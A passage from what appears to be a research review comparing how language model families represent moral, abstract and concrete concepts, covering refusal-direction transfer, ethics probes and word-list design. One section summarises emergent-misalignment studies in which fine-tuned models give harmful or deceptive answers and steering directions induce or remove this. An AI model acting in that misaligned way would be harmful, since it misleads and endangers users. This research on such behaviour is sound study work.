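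The most useful baseline would be the cosine between different axes in different models, such as refusal in Llama and toxicity in Qwen. A cosine of 0.91 between the two models' refusal axes would mean much less if this baseline were 0.8 than if it were 0.1. Kim and Han don't report this baseline, although they note from a two-dimensional plot that refusal lies near toxicity and mathematics near scientific reasoning.

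The nearest substitute is a test in which a probe identified which of the ten axes a text came from. It was right 83 percent of the time on the four similar families, compared with 10 percent by chance. This shows that the anchor coordinates carry specific information, but the ten sets of texts mostly came from different datasets, so the probe could often find the right axis just by recognising the dataset. Where two axes came from the same dataset, the probe often failed. In Mistral, it correctly classified every text about gender bias but only 1 percent of those about racial bias, nearly all of which it classified as gender bias.

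Steering provides better evidence of specificity. Kim and Han averaged the anchor coordinates from the other four families and converted the average into a direction in Mistral, without using any labelled Mistral examples.

| Outcome in Mistral | Transferred direction | Native direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, original dataset | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
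| Refusal, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |

Each figure is the change in the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the strongest push against the direction and the strongest push along it. JailbreakBench and XSTest are two other sets of harmful and harmless requests. The transferred directions had much larger effects than the random one. For refusal, their effects on JailbreakBench and XSTest were close to those of the native direction, while for sentiment they were less than half as large as the native direction's. But the "refusal rate" was the share of answers that a safety classifier judged safe, so a safe and helpful answer also counted as a refusal. For mathematics, strong pushes either way along any direction, including the random one, sharply reduced accuracy. Kim and Han did not report steering for toxicity.

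Gemma's low cosines are hard to interpret. Its toxicity cosine with the other families is only 0.23, but a probe trained on those families separated toxic comments from news in Gemma 93 percent of the time, so anchor coordinates do capture some information that Gemma shares with them. Anchor coordinates can't adjust for stretching, so the low cosines may reflect differences in how strongly Gemma represents each property as well as in how it arranges them. Fitting a linear map between Gemma and another family on unrelated texts would help separate the two.

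### Probes for ethical theories

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tried to transfer moral probes between model families. The study had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason through moral problems in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step relied on each. Linear probes then predicted this division from the activations.

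Prediction error was measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. Native probes had errors of 0.123 in Llama and 0.137 in Qwen. Probes transferred from the other model had an error of 0.182 in both, which is 48 percent higher than the native probe's error in Llama and 33 percent higher in Qwen. Always predicting the average division for each step, without using the activations, would have had lower errors than the transferred probes, at 0.159 in Llama and 0.165 in Qwen.

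Huang, Kwak and An conclude that most of the representation is specific to each model. But they apparently applied each probe directly to the other model's activations, without using a map or anchors to align the two models. Even two models with identical moral geometry would fail this test if their axes differed, as those of separately trained models usually do. The result therefore shows that unconverted probes don't transfer, which we would expect anyway, but not whether converted ones would. Converting the probes with a linear map fitted on ordinary text, and using non-moral probes as a comparison, could settle this for the same two models.

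### Directions for broadly harmful conduct

Some models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, also give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. If there is a direction behind this behavior, it might be closer to a general sense of "bad" than the directions for toxicity or refusal are.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a misalignment direction in Qwen2.5-14B by subtracting the average activation for acceptable answers from the average for misaligned ones. When they added this direction to the ordinary chat model's activations, up to half of its answers were misaligned. They then took a direction from a copy trained on bad medical advice and removed it from another copy, trained on reckless sports advice. Misaligned answers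 in the second copy fell from 20.2 to 4.5 percent.

No map was needed because both copies started from the same model and so had nearly the same axes. The result shows that different harmful training sets act on similar structure in one model. Soligo and colleagues suggest that this structure may have existed before fine-tuning. The experiment did not test whether another developer's model has the same structure.

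They also showed that different directions can have similar effects. They trained another copy in which fine-tuning could only add multiples of a single vector. This vector also caused misalignment, but its cosine similarity with the earlier direction was just 0.04, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions in a space of that size. The changes the two directions caused in later activations were more alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.42. Comparing models at only one layer could therefore miss similarities that appear in later layers.

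*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment Across Language Model Families* (Syed, 2026) tested transfer between model families. Syed fine-tuned four small models, one each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on the same insecure code. Syed then measured "code spillover", which is how many of a model's answers to 115 prompts contained stray code. This number rose from 4 in each original model to between 43 and 76 after fine-tuning.

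For each model, Syed subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's to get the model's native direction. Removing this direction cut the number of answers with stray code by 21 to 51. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random directions of the same length had almost no effect, so the reduction was specific to the native direction. The evidence for this was borderline in Gemma.

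Syed then transferred each direction to the other three models with a linear map fitted by ridge regression, which penalizes large entries in the matrix. Six of the 12 transfers reduced the number of answers with stray code, by 13 to 46. But in all six, a random direction of the same length achieved at least half the reduction, so the effect did not depend much on which direction was transferred, and Syed also concludes that the transfer was not specific. Random directions had almost no effect in the tests within Qwen, Llama and Ministral, so the transferred directions were probably longer than the ones used there, and a change that large may have disrupted the models' output in general.

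These results are weak evidence about morality either way, because stray code is not a moral judgement and the direction separates a fine-tuned model from its original rather than harmful answers from harmless ones. Syed also fine-tuned Qwen on secure code as a control, but the control may not have worked as intended. Its direction separated the two versions of the model no better than chance, with an effect size of exactly zero, although any fine-tuning should shift the activations a little.

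### How far harm and refusal stand for morality

The strongest transfer results concern refusal and harm, so their relevance depends on how closely those two concepts relate to morality. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson found that the relationship differs between model families.

The main test used pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request into the other and measured how much the model's tendency to refuse changed. He then copied only the part of the activations in a moral subspace built from texts such as *Moral Stories* and ETHICS. The share of the original effect that remained shows how much refusal depends on moral content. He also measured the effect on the model's moral judgement, and repeated the test with a single harm direction.

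| Model | Refusal, moral subspace only | Moral judgement, moral subspace only | Refusal, harm direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | About 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

In Llama, refusal draws on about as broad a range of moral content as moral judgement does. In OLMo-3, refusal depends mostly on harm, and about three quarters of what drives it lies outside the moral subspace. Qwen falls in between, but 19 pairs were too few to determine whether its refusal draws on less moral content than its judgement does. Refusal in GPT-OSS-20B also seems to depend mainly on harm, although the evidence is a correlation between directions rather than a causal test.

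The samples were small, and the conditions differed across the three models. Even in OLMo-3, where Reblitz-Richardson had 42 pairs, the confidence interval for the main comparison between refusal and judgement included zero. The contrast between OLMo-3 and Llama is large, but it needs replication.

Kim and Han also studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found that their refusal directions had a cosine of 0.90 in anchor coordinates. The two models can therefore separate harmful from harmless requests in much the same way, even if their refusals draw on different amounts of moral content. The similarity may also come from how developers train chat models. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the base model, so most of it formed after pretraining, when the developer trained the model to follow instructions. Developers who train their models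 to refuse similar requests could produce similar refusal directions in models with quite different moral geometry.

Harm is also only a partial proxy for morality. In GPT-OSS-20B, only 18% of the harm direction lay inside the moral subspace. This is several times more than expected by chance, so the two concepts do overlap. But a direction trained on dangerous requests may not respond to a broken promise, an unfair share or a betrayed friend.

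## Comparing moral concepts with concrete ones

A similarity score for moral concepts is hard to interpret without a score for concrete concepts to compare it with. If two models score 0.7 on words like "betrayal" and "fairness" but 0.9 on words like "hammer" and "river", they represent the moral concepts less similarly than the concrete ones. A score of 0.7 on both would show no such difference. Kim and Han compared refusal and toxicity with mathematics, but mathematics is also abstract, so their results don't show how moral concepts compare with concrete ones.

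Models trained on different texts might agree more closely on "hammer" than on "fairness", because the hammers people write about have much the same shape and use, whereas writers disagree about what is fair. But people define fairness and argue about it in writing, and seldom describe how a hammer feels in the hand. Models that learn only from text might therefore agree more closely on abstract concepts than on sensory ones.

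### No direct test so far

No published study appears to have scored moral and concrete concepts separately in the same pairs of language models. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) comes closest, comparing 23 base models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

One of their tests used 40 words that people had rated from 1 (most abstract) to 5 (most concrete). The list runs from "belief" (1.19) and "goodness" (1.38) to "folder" (4.93) and "carpet" (4.96). For each word, they collected 100 Wikipedia passages containing it and recorded the activation at that word in each. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how closely two models matched in which uses of the word had similar activations. At matching depths, CKA was above 0.7 for most pairs of models, with a modest drop near the final layers.

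This method gives every word its own score, so the same data could show whether models agree more on "carpet" than on "goodness", but Hu and colleagues report only combined scores. Even the separate scores would provide little evidence about morality, because "goodness" is the only clearly moral word on the list. They would also measure only how the uses of one word relate to each other, so they couldn't show whether goodness lies closer to fairness than to loyalty.

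In a second test, Hu and colleagues did compare words with one another. They placed about 300 words in the same six prompts, and CKA was again above 0.7 for most pairs of models. However, they grouped the words by their similarity to other words, not by their concreteness.

Their third test did involve concreteness. They put about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt, then in prompts about things such as the feelings a word evokes or a typical situation involving it, and measured how each word's activation moved when the prompt changed. In four models from different families, more abstract words tended to move in directions further from the average. The correlations between concreteness and this deviation ranged from −0.21 to −0.41. Similarity scores may therefore depend more on the choice of sentences for abstract words than for concrete ones.

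### How a mixed word list can inflate a score

Researchers often use word lists that contain both abstract and concrete words. Two models can get a high similarity score on such a list just because both separate abstract words from concrete ones.

Suppose a list has 20 abstract and 20 concrete words, which form 780 pairs. In both models, two words of the same kind are more similar than two words of different kinds, by 0.2 on average. The similarities also vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, but this variation is unrelated between the models. If $p$ is the share of same-kind pairs (380 of 780), $g$ is the gap and $s$ is the standard deviation, the correlation between the two models' tables is

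$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\,g^2}{p(1-p)\,g^2 + s^2} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.01} = 0.5$$

| Pairs | Number | Correlation between the models |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 780 | 0.5 |
| Two abstract words | 190 | 0 |
| Two concrete words | 190 | 0 |
| One word of each kind | 400 | 0 |

These models agree only on which words are abstract, but that is enough to produce a correlation of 0.5, which looks like moderate agreement. A list of moral words that includes both "cruelty" and "kindness" can produce a similarly misleading correlation, because both models may simply separate unpleasant words from pleasant ones.

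Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025), in *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, measured how much concreteness contributes to the match between models and people. They showed 40 German speakers three nouns at a time and asked which was least like the other two. The participants judged all 9,880 possible triplets of 40 nouns, and the researchers built a table of the nouns' similarities from these choices. They then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare this table with the word vectors of five models.

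| Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.53 |
| fastText | 0.51 |
| BERT large | 0.37 |
| BERT base | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 |

To remove concreteness, they fitted a regression that predicts a word's vector from its concreteness rating, then subtracted the prediction from the vector. The correlations with people fell by 20.6 percent on average. The largest drop was 26 percent, in word2vec, which would lower its correlation from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, word length or similarity of spelling never lowered a correlation by 8 percent or more.

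Iaia and colleagues conclude that people and language models converge on concreteness but not on other dimensions. The results support the first part better than the second. About four fifths of the correlation remained after they removed concreteness, so people and models probably share other structure that the study didn't identify. Some of what remained could still reflect concreteness, because the regression removes only what is linearly related to the ratings. Removing valence also changed the correlation significantly for fastText and GPT-2, though by less than removing concreteness did.

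The choice of words probably made concreteness look more important than it would in an ordinary list. Iaia and colleagues drew all 40 nouns from the cluster of related nouns that varied most in concreteness, and they deliberately included eight very concrete and eight very abstract ones. The models are also old and small, and the vectors came from each model's input, before any layer had processed them. The 20.6 percent figure may therefore not apply to the middle layers of current models.

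A classifier can detect concreteness in a set of representations even when concreteness isn't the main influence on how similar they are. Hendrikx and Beinborn (2020), in *The Fluidity of Concept Representations in Human Brain Signals*, analysed brain scans of 16 people thinking about concrete and abstract concepts. In three brain regions, a classifier could tell the two kinds apart for more than three quarters of the participants. But when an algorithm sorted the scans into two clusters without labels, abstract concepts made up about half of each cluster, the same share as in the whole set, so some other property evidently influenced the similarities more. Researchers comparing language models can score abstract and concrete words separately instead of guessing how much concreteness matters.

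### Similarity of features by category

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares the features that sparse autoencoders find in different models and reports separate scores for several categories of concept. Many of the features respond to one recognisable subject, such as months or anger.

The researchers gave two models the same text and paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other that responded most similarly. They then checked whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models. Their main measure was SVCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that first discards directions with little variance and produces a score from 0 to 1. They assigned features to categories according to the words that activated them most strongly. As a baseline, they shuffled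 the pairings within each category.

The table shows one pair of layers from two Pythia models (70 and 160 million parameters) and one from Gemma-1 2B and Gemma-2 2B.

| Category | Pythia: features | Score | Shuffled average | Gemma: features | Score | Shuffled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
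| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

In both pairs of models, emotions score well above nature, which is probably the most concrete category. We would expect the opposite if models agreed best on things people can see and touch. The number of features doesn't explain the difference. Small categories get higher scores by chance, but rescaling each score so that the shuffled average is zero, as in null calibration, roughly corrects for this. After rescaling, emotions score 0.80 in Pythia and 0.55 in Gemma, while nature scores 0.43 and 0.21.

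The scores for small categories are imprecise, though. In Gemma, shuffled pairs of country features scored 0.17 on average but reached the real score of 0.39 about 7 percent of the time. The emotion scores could also be inaccurate, because they are based on only 24 and 35 features.

The method also favours agreement because it scores only features already known to respond to similar words. Lan and colleagues discarded any pair of features with no top-activating words in common, keeping only about 10 to 30 percent of pairs. Agreement also looked much weaker with RSA. For one pair of layers in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, the features from all categories together scored 0.70 with SVCCA but only 0.195 with RSA. Two models could therefore have a high SVCCA score for emotions and still differ in which emotions they represent as close together.

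Both models in each pair come from the same developer, partly because the method compares responses to the same tokens and so needs models that tokenize text in the same way. The two Pythia models are especially closely related because, as Hu and colleagues note, all Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order. None of the categories is moral. Emotions come closest, but a model could represent "rage" and "dread" without representing wrongdoing.

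*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) suggests that agreement on emotions extends beyond a single model family. It compared language models' answers about how people feeling each of 15 emotions appraise their situation. For every emotion, the models agreed with one another more closely than random groups of people did. Models from the same family did not agree significantly more than those from different families. The comparison used answers rather than activations, and because it covered only emotions, it can't show whether models agree even more closely on concrete concepts.

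*SharedSAE* (2026) fits one dictionary of features to several language models, so researchers would not have to pair features from separate dictionaries. This could make it easier to check whether moral features are shared as often as features for tools or animals.

### Do models agree more on what people put into words?

Most research on this question compares models with people, not with each other. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties such as emotional arousal and how easy something is to imagine, six covered the senses, and five covered movements of different body parts.

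The researchers tested whether a model's ratings were less similar to a person's than two people's ratings were to each other. They found no shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for movement. RSA gave a similar result, but the gap between the sensory and non-sensorimotor scales depended on the developer. Similarity was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the senses in the two OpenAI models, but 0.23 to 0.24 lower in the two Google models.

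The contrast in these results is between properties rather than words, so they don't imply that models represent "fairness" better than "hammer". A hammer has emotional associations, and people can rate how far they experience justice through sight or hearing. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study, analysed GPT-4's ratings separately for abstract and concrete words and found the same overall pattern in both. Text may therefore be a poor source of information about the sensory properties of abstract words as well as concrete ones.

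More recent models have largely closed the gap for the senses. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, including how strongly each word relates to morality. The table shows how well some models' ratings correlated with people's. The "internal" column averages the scales for emotion, polarity (how positive or negative a word is), morality and thought.

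| Model | Senses | Movement | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The smallest models do far better on internal properties than on sensory ones, as expected from the argument from text, but the strongest models do better on sensory ones. Image training isn't necessary for this, since Qwen3 8B, a text-only model, reached 0.81 on sensory properties. Models of every size are weak on movement.

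These figures also limit how much two models can disagree. If two models' ratings on a scale correlate with people's at 0.87 and 0.89, the formula for two models and a shared template implies that the models' ratings correlate with each other at 0.55 or higher. For correlations of 0.78 and 0.75, the lower limit is only 0.17. Strong models must therefore agree fairly well in their ratings for the senses, but their agreement on internal properties could range from weak to almost perfect.

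Ratings can also understate what a model represents. In Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Chlapanis and colleagues found individual sparse-autoencoder features that tracked people's sensory ratings, even though the models' own sensory ratings were poor. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites related evidence that fine-tuning a model on a subset of human ratings substantially improves its sensorimotor judgements. Comparing activations might therefore show more agreement about the senses than comparing answers does.

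The same 21 models all matched people more closely on concrete words than on abstract ones when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to describe words freely. Each model listed five properties for each of 235 abstract and 119 concrete words. Another model sorted the properties into four categories, such as situations and inner states, and the researchers compared each category's share with its share in people's responses. GPT-5.4's correlation with people, for example, was 0.48 for concrete words and 0.30 for abstract ones, while two groups of people would correlate at 0.92 for both kinds of word.

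The researchers then compared three of the models with one another. On abstract words, the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people, while on concrete words they resembled each other and people about equally. The models' lower agreement with people on abstract words could produce this difference by itself, so the difference doesn't show that the models agree with each other more on abstract words than on concrete ones.

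Two other studies involving people give mixed results. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) measured how much of seven people's brain activity could be explained both by Llama 2 7B's representations and by a set of semantic properties. This shared part was larger for the ten most concrete properties than for the ten most abstract, across the whole brain and in three of four language regions. By contrast, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that the same traits, including the size of a model's internal vectors and whether it was instruction-tuned, predicted how human-like the model was on both concrete concepts and 213 emotion words.

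### Which words match between vision and language

Comparisons between language models and image models show which properties of words, apart from their meaning, affect a match. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, fitted a rotation from an image model's space to a language model's. They then converted the image vector for each new concept and checked whether a correct word was among the 100 nearest out of 79,059. By chance, this would happen about 0.15 percent of the time. The best pair, the image model ResNet152 and the language model OPT-30B, succeeded for 64 percent of concepts, but the rate varied a lot with the type of word:

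| Property | Easier words | Harder words |
|---|---|---|
| Number of senses | One: 57% | Four or more: 25% |
| Frequency | Outside the 100,000 most common: 64% | Among the 10,000 most common: 25% |
| Variety of the word's uses in Wikipedia | Low: 68% | High: 44% |
| Variety of the images | Low: 71% | High: 58% |

Many moral words are among those that are harder to match. "Fair", for example, is a common word that can mean just, pale or a travelling carnival, so it would probably match poorly even if the two models represented justice identically. Many moral words are also adjectives or verbs. In a smaller test with 1,690 candidate words, Li and colleagues fitted a rotation only on nouns, and it succeeded for 57 percent of adjectives and 61 percent of verbs. When they fitted and tested a rotation on all three parts of speech, it succeeded for 82 percent of words.

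Some of these effects also occur between language models. Iaia and colleagues cite an earlier comparison which found that agreement between models was lower for very frequent words and varied by part of speech.

It is an open question whether image and language models represent concrete concepts like "dog" and "chair" more similarly than abstract ones like "freedom" and "justice". *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), a study of similarity between the two kinds of model, leaves this to future research. The answer would not settle the question for two language models, since both learn about justice from text, while an image model has little data to learn about it from.

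### A fair test

A direct test could use three lists of 60 nouns: moral words such as "betrayal" and "fairness", abstract words with no moral content such as "duration" and "failure", and concrete words such as "hammer" and "wound". Moral words are also abstract, so without the second list researchers couldn't tell whether a low score for moral words came from their moral content or their abstractness.

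The lists should match in several other ways:

| What to match | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Frequency and number of senses | Moral words could score lower because they are common and ambiguous |
| Variety of each word's uses | An average over many different uses could be a poor summary of the word |
| Valence, including its range | Moral words could score higher because both models separate pleasant words from unpleasant ones |
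| Similarity among the words on a list | Concrete words could score higher because both models separate tools, animals and landscapes |
| Number of words | Chance scores could differ between the lists |

Valence will be the hardest to match. Moral nouns tend to be strongly positive or negative, while most names of objects are fairly neutral, so the concrete list would need words like "sewage", "wound" and "kitten". Similarity among the words is easier to match, because researchers can measure it in advance with an independent set of word vectors, as Hu and colleagues did.

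For each pair of models, researchers would compute a separate similarity score within each list, so that the difference between abstract and concrete words can't affect the scores. Each list gives 1,770 pairs of words, enough for a detailed comparison. RSA and mutual nearest neighbours would both be suitable measures, with null calibration to correct for chance.

They would also need many sentences for each word, since the choice of sentences may matter more for abstract words. Noise from this choice lowers the correlation between two models. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reliabilities of the two models' tables, then approximately

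$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

Suppose the true correlation between two models is 0.8 for both moral and concrete words. If the reliabilities are 0.9 for concrete words and 0.6 for moral ones, the observed correlations will be 0.72 and 0.48, even though the models are equally similar on both. Researchers can estimate a table's reliability by building it twice, from separate halves of the sentences, and comparing the two versions. Correcting for reliability works only if the two models are given different sentences, because shared sentences would give both models some of the same errors.

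Ten base models from different families would give 45 pairs. These pairs aren't independent, because each model appears in nine of them, so the confidence intervals should come from resampling both models and words. Researchers could then repeat the test with instruction-tuned versions, because similar safety training could make their representations of moral words in particular more alike. They could also test whether training on images makes models' representations of concrete words such as "hammer" more alike. For this they could use the design of *Grounded Concreteness* (2026), which compares text-only models with vision-language models while keeping the underlying language model as similar as possible.

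A version that used sentences would be closer to the research on moral directions. Each list would become a set of matched sentence pairs built on contrasts such as kind and cruel, certain and uncertain, or wet and dry. It would need many contrasts of each type, because a handful of directions gives too few similarities to compare.

| Result | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Concrete words score higher than both abstract lists, which score about the same | Models agree more on things people can see and touch, and morality is like other abstract subjects |
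| Moral words score lower than both other lists | Models disagree about morality in particular |
| Both abstract lists score higher than concrete words | Models agree more on concepts that people mainly learn through language |
| Moral words score higher than both other lists | Models agree especially well on morality, or the lists still differ in valence |
| All three lists score about the same | The match on moral words reflects how similar the models are in general |

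The last result would be convincing only if the confidence intervals were narrow enough to rule out a difference that matters in practice. Researchers should decide how large a difference matters before they run the test. For example, if a moral direction has to work in another model about as well as a concrete one does, they could first measure how much transfer worsens when the similarity score falls by 0.1.

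## Testing whether shared training text explains the match

Even if two models matched closely on moral words, the score would not show why. Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of web pages, and they train some on other models' answers. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, one of the models in which Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan tested their ethics probes, is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Two models could therefore have similar moral geometry simply because they were trained on much of the same text.

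To test whether shared training text explains the match, researchers change the text and check whether the geometry of the representations changes too. So far, they have mainly varied the text's language and the period it comes from.

### English and Chinese in one model

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, tested whether probes for moral concepts in Llama-3.1 work across English and Chinese. They used 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese sentences, each built around a keyword from a dictionary of moral terms in that language. The sentences cover a virtue and a vice for each of five moral foundations, which makes ten classes. For each class and language, they trained a linear probe to pick out that class from the other nine, then tested it on the other language. Their main measure is the gap between the two directions of transfer:

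$$\delta = \text{accuracy}(\text{English} \to \text{Chinese}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{Chinese} \to \text{English})$$

| Class | Gap | Which probes transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Care (virtue and vice) | −0.28 | Chinese probes do better on English |
| Loyalty, vice (betrayal) | −0.29 | Chinese probes do better on English |
| Authority, virtue (respect) | +0.22 | English probes do better on Chinese |
| Sanctity, virtue (purity) | +0.30 | English probes do better on Chinese |
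| Sanctity, vice (degradation) | Under 0.06 either way | Both transfer well |
| Fairness vice, loyalty virtue, authority vice | Under 0.06 either way | Both transfer poorly |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the two languages have a "shared yet different" moral subspace, and they attribute the differences to culture. The Chinese idea of care, for example, may include the Confucian virtue of *ren*, a broad benevolence, so that a Chinese probe recognises English care more easily than an English probe recognises Chinese care.

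The dictionaries could also produce these gaps. The Chinese dictionary lists incorruptibility under loyalty, while an English reader would probably put refusing a bribe under fairness. A loyalty probe trained on one language would then fail on the other even if the model represented bribery identically in both. A change of language may also shift all the scores in the same direction, as the change of style did for the OLMo probes. An English probe that ranked the Chinese sentences perfectly could still label them all "care" and score only 50% on a balanced test. Measuring how well each probe ranks the sentences, without a fixed boundary, would remove this problem.

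Successful transfer shows that a probe relies on more than spelling, since the two languages share almost no written words. But Llama-3.1 learned from both languages and can translate between them, so the probe may be detecting "betray" and its Chinese equivalent. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, also wrote all the sentences in both languages. Because a single model processed both languages, the experiment can't show whether two models trained on different text would agree.

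### Separate models for separate languages

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) compared separately trained models in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. They used one small BERT-type model for each of five languages (Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese), each trained on text in its own language, such as books and Wikipedia for English. They also tested XLM-R, a multilingual model of about the same size. For each model, they translated the verbs and questions that Schramowski and colleagues had used to find BERT's moral direction, extracted a direction, and scored the same actions along it.

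| Models compared | Correlation of scores between languages |
|---|---|
| Five single-language models | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Five languages within XLM-R | 0.78 to 0.95 |
| Five languages within a version of XLM-R trained to copy an English model | 0.96 to 0.98 |

The ten correlations between single-language models average 0.90, and the ten within XLM-R average 0.89. Models that shared neither weights nor a language therefore matched about as closely as the languages within XLM-R did. If the match came only from training on the same documents, we would expect the separate models to match much less closely.

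The separate models shared some training text because Hämmerl and colleagues first tuned every model on translations of one English dataset, with 433,000 examples, to get useful sentence vectors. Before tuning, the English, Czech and German models' scores correlated with people's answers at only −0.13, 0.07 and 0.10. Afterwards, the correlations were 0.86, 0.81 and 0.84. The tuning may only have made existing moral information easier to read, or it may have supplied much of the structure that the models share. Tuning each model on examples written independently in its own language would help distinguish these explanations.

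Two models can also correlate near 0.9 despite a lot of disagreement when the actions range from killing to smiling, for the same reason that a mixed word list inflates a score. If good actions average +0.5 and bad ones −0.5, two models that agree only on these averages would still reach about 0.90 if scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.17.

The version of XLM-R in the last row of the table was trained to give each translated sentence nearly the same vector that an English model gave the original. Its scores in different languages correlated almost perfectly with one another, but only at 0.81 to 0.85 with people's answers. Training on another model's outputs can thus make representations more alike without making them much more like people's judgements. It is less clear how far this applies to current chat models, which usually learn from another model's text rather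 than its vectors.

Mixing languages in training can also cause errors. XLM-R scored the German phrase "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") at +0.65, probably because *Gift* looks like the English word "gift". The German-only model scored it at −0.61.

### Later comparisons of answers

Most later work on language compares answers instead of activations. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) found large differences between English and Chinese moral judgements, with effect sizes above 1.6, while translation errors accounted for less than 0.025. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gave models a questionnaire on moral foundations. In each model, the English scores differed from those in other languages on several foundations, which is evidence against models applying English norms in every language.

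*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in six languages. One of its datasets contains dilemmas that people had judged in their own language, so translation can't explain the results. On F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. These differences probably reflect language ability as well as moral content, because a model that reads Hindi poorly will give worse answers even if it represents morality the same way in Hindi and English.

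The reasons models gave varied less than their judgements. In Qwen3.5-27B's explanations, utilitarian reasoning was most common in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning was most common.

Farid and colleagues then looked for the source of such reasoning in training text. They traced OLMo-2-32B's answers with OLMoTrace, a tool that searches a model's training data for exact phrases from its answers. Only about 3 percent of the text in its English answers matched the training data word for word. The matching web pages were mostly in the language of the answer: 97 percent for English answers, 89 percent for Chinese and 85 percent for Spanish. They conclude that models can share moral reasoning without sharing training evidence.

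The low overlap is good evidence that OLMo-2 doesn't simply repeat memorized moral verdicts. The rest of the argument is weaker. A Chinese answer is very unlikely to match an English page word for word, so the search would find mostly Chinese sources even if the model had learned its moral reasoning from English text. The search would also miss paraphrases. The similar reasoning across languages was found in Qwen, but the search covered OLMo's training data. Farid and colleagues caution that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer.

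Similar answers can also rest on different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 items adapted from ETHICS and choose the principles behind some of their judgements, such as harm, honesty or keeping promises. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict on 88 to 89 percent of items. But on commonsense items, the overlap between the principles that people and models chose was only 0.35, where 1 means identical choices. Two people overlapped by only 0.42, so much of this disagreement is ordinary variation in how people explain a judgement. The overlap among the three models was much higher, at 0.69. Shared training text could explain why they resemble one another more than people do, but so could similar instruction tuning. Stated reasons may also differ from whatever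 produced the verdict.

### Text from other periods

The Moral Choice Machine scores an action by whether a question about that action lies closer to "yes" or "no". In an early test of historical text, Schramowski and colleagues retrained the machine's sentence encoder separately on books from 1510 to 1899, Reuters news from 1987 to 2009, and a set of religious texts and national constitutions.

Some scores changed with the source:

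- Marrying and becoming a good parent were among the most positive actions in news from 1987 and 1996–97. Both ranked lower in news from 2008–09, while going to work and to school ranked higher.
- Eating meat and animal products became less positive over the same news collections.
- Trusting strangers was acceptable in the religious texts and constitutions, but not in the books or the news.

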